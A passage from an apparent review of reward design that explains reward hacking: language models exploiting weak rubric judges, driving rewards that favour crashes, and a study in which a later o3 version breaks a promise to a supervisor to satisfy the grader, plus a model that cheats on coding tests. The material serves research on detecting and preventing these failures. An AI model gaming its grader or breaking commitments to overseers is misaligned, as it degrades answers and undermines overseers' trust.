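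*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the reference policy. For the taxi, the reference could be the company's human drivers, and a reward for speed would be hackable if a taxi trained on it served passengers worse than the drivers do. The company could test this if it had an independent measure of good service.

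### Judges as proxies

In an early experimental study, Pan and colleagues (2022) built faulty rewards by hand and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. More recent work has examined rubric rewards, where the judge's verdicts are the proxies.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. One judge supplied the reward, and three stronger models from different families checked its verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected:

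| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the model increasingly learned to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria. The pattern was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the test with doctor-written rubrics, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

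The researchers sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a whole requirement when the answer met only part of it, such as giving one of two required facts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or an answer that was only on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many. Splitting a criterion with two requirements into two criteria would probably prevent some of these mistakes.

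A stronger judge doesn't help with qualities the rubric leaves out. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included, and the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so their preferences aren't conclusive, but this disagreement is a good reason to have people read the answers.

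Regularly regrading the model's answers can detect this kind of exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to grade the current model's answers every 20 steps, on questions unlike the training ones. If the training judge's scores diverge from the stronger judge's, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. To counter this, the paper leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each step so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

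Mahmoud and colleagues also found a check that needs no judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood correlated with the stronger judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of them. A developer could therefore use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

To test such detectors, researchers need cases where they already know what the model can exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) create such cases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the judge. They can then see when the model starts to exploit a bias and whether a detector flags it.

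### A crash every 110 meters

One weight can make a reward dangerous even when the components are right and measured accurately. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined the rewards in ten of them in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. With CARLA's reward, the crash scored 501 and staying parked scored 0, because half a kilometer of progress earned 500 points and the crash deducted almost nothing.

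For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across:

| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 20 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | 100 | −1 |

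If $p$ is the probability of crossing safely, driving and waiting are equally good when

$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

The solution is $p \approx 0.835$. A car that crashes in one attempt out of seven should still drive under this reward. At the break-even point, the car makes about five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 meters long, so the car can collide every 110 meters and still break even.

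Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a collision about every kilometer was acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. They had to guess some speeds and distances and left out discounting, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where crashes injure nobody.

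Correcting the weight isn't easy. A safe crossing is worth 1.8 points more than waiting, and 100,000 kilometers is 5 million crossings, so the collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 9 million for crossing and waiting to break even at one collision per 100,000 kilometers. An untrained agent facing that penalty would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or gradually raising the penalty to its true value during training, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did with their falling robot.

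This calculation belongs to a set of eight checks:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Rewards or papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward guides behavior without a guarantee that this is safe | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preferences | A clearly worse outcome has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Risk | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The reward encourages a bad habit of the trained agent | 1 mild case |
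| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two components measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| Description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or when an episode ends | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the checks from shaping to loopholes reveals a fault in the reward. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

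The mild loophole was in the racing game. The reward penalized any distance from the center of the track, so the car stayed there even when another line was faster. Knox and colleagues suspect they found no worse loopholes because designers had already removed them by tuning the rewards. To test for a loophole, they suggest calculating the return of a recorded drive that shows a bad habit, then of the same drive without the habit. If the second return is lower, the reward probably encourages the habit.

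### Earning points without doing the task

A component that rewards a necessary step can make the agent stop at that step. Suppose a taxi has to charge before each fare, and a full cycle of charging, driving and returning takes 50 minutes. Each completed fare earns 100 points, or 2 per minute. If the designer adds 5 points for each minute at the charger, the taxi earns more by never leaving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes a similar example, in which rewarding an intermediate step at a twentieth of the goal's value is enough to keep the agent there.

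Verma's additive reward for the search agent, which had five weighted terms, failed in a less obvious way. At training step 500, the model answered 26.8% of the test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score was about 88%, but exact accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The model was earning reward for well-supported, economical answers even though fewer of them were right. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, when training broke down, but his own figures show that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. He doubled the maximum answer length in case the model was running out of space, and training broke down again.

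Verma concluded that changing the weights would only change which components the model exploited. He replaced the sum with

$$R = F + F\sigma(F) \times B, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

where $F$ is a correctness score from 0 to 1 and $B$ is the weighted total of the other components. The factor $F\sigma(F)$ works as a gate that is closed at $F = 0$ and opens gradually, reaching 0.73 at $F = 1$. For example:

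| Answer | $F$ | $B$ | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but well presented | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly right, poorly presented | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right and well presented | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The additive reward ranks the wrong answer above the partly right one, and the gated reward corrects this. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped. Liu and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they rewarded short answers only if those answers were correct.

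If the model almost never gets an answer right, the gate stays closed and the model learns almost nothing from the other components. The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a model that fails after twenty useless searches gets the same reward of 0 as one that fails after a single search.

The evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters. In a later comparison, an additive reward did worse than the gated one but didn't cause a collapse, so something else probably contributed to the original collapse. A gate with a fixed weight did worst of the four alternatives Verma tested.

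A separate accuracy test with enough questions would have revealed the problem early. Verma calculates that, at an accuracy near 50%, a 36-question test has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, too wide to detect a 7-point fall. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. This matters mainly because a reward that suits one learning algorithm may not suit others.

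The test used a simple game in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets hungry again whenever it stops eating, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

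Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the scores the agents achieved. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each update moves the agent's estimates) and ranked the rewards again. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones, at 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they compared four algorithms' rankings of 107 expert-written rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

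Each reward had only ten training runs, so chance would have weakened these correlations. The discount factor can also change which policy is best, as it did for the taxi's late braking, so the comparison across discount factors partly tests different goals. But some differences were too large to be due to chance. Across 1,000 further runs, one reward gave a total score of about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99.

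Reward tuning makes many comparisons between algorithms unreliable. If researchers tuned the reward with their own algorithm, a rival may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Retraining with a second algorithm or discount factor is a simple check, but it takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same game and choose an algorithm within an hour. Participants tried about four rewards each on average. All but one added hints, although the algorithms could learn from the plain score.

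Only 47% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was right for every placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, so a designer who tested only such placements could easily have missed a fault in the reward.

Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy cases, 15 (68%) had overfitted it to their own setup. One expert's submitted reward scored about 1,000 with a standard algorithm, while a reward they had rejected scored about 138,000 with it. However, the test for overfitting was fairly broad, because it counted anyone whose final reward did clearly worse than one of their earlier rewards under any of three standard algorithms, even if the expert had trained with other settings.

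The most common error was to judge each state separately. Of the 30 experts, 83% reasoned about how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states seems sensible.

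A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is 9 steps from the water. The agent earns 2.7 points walking there, earns 10 eating for about ten steps, and loses 9 walking back thirsty. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food. An agent that stands at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and averages at least 0.18 even with occasional thirst, so it collects more reward by never eating. The designer could have found the error before training by adding up the rewards for a few complete plans, as with the taxi routes.

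### What the model is trying to do

Suppose a reward passes all these checks and always gives the highest score to the behavior its developers want. One model might behave well because it is trying to do what the developers want, and another because it is trying to satisfy the grader, the process that assigns the reward. Both get the same score, so the reward doesn't favor the first model.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents, giving each copy opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. They avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize the test.

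They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job:

| What the documents claimed | Earlier version broke the promise | Later version broke the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the job; OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
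| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership prefers finishing the job | 24% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader much more closely, even when it believed its developers wanted something else. This tendency also increased over the run on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. Models that have had safety training might behave differently.

These results suggest that reward can strengthen a model's thoughts about the grader, though they don't show that every trained agent wants reward. More varied training wouldn't necessarily remove such thoughts, because a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded would still score well.

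Flawed rewards may increase reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Removing components that a model can exploit may therefore reduce reward-seeking, but can't rule it out.
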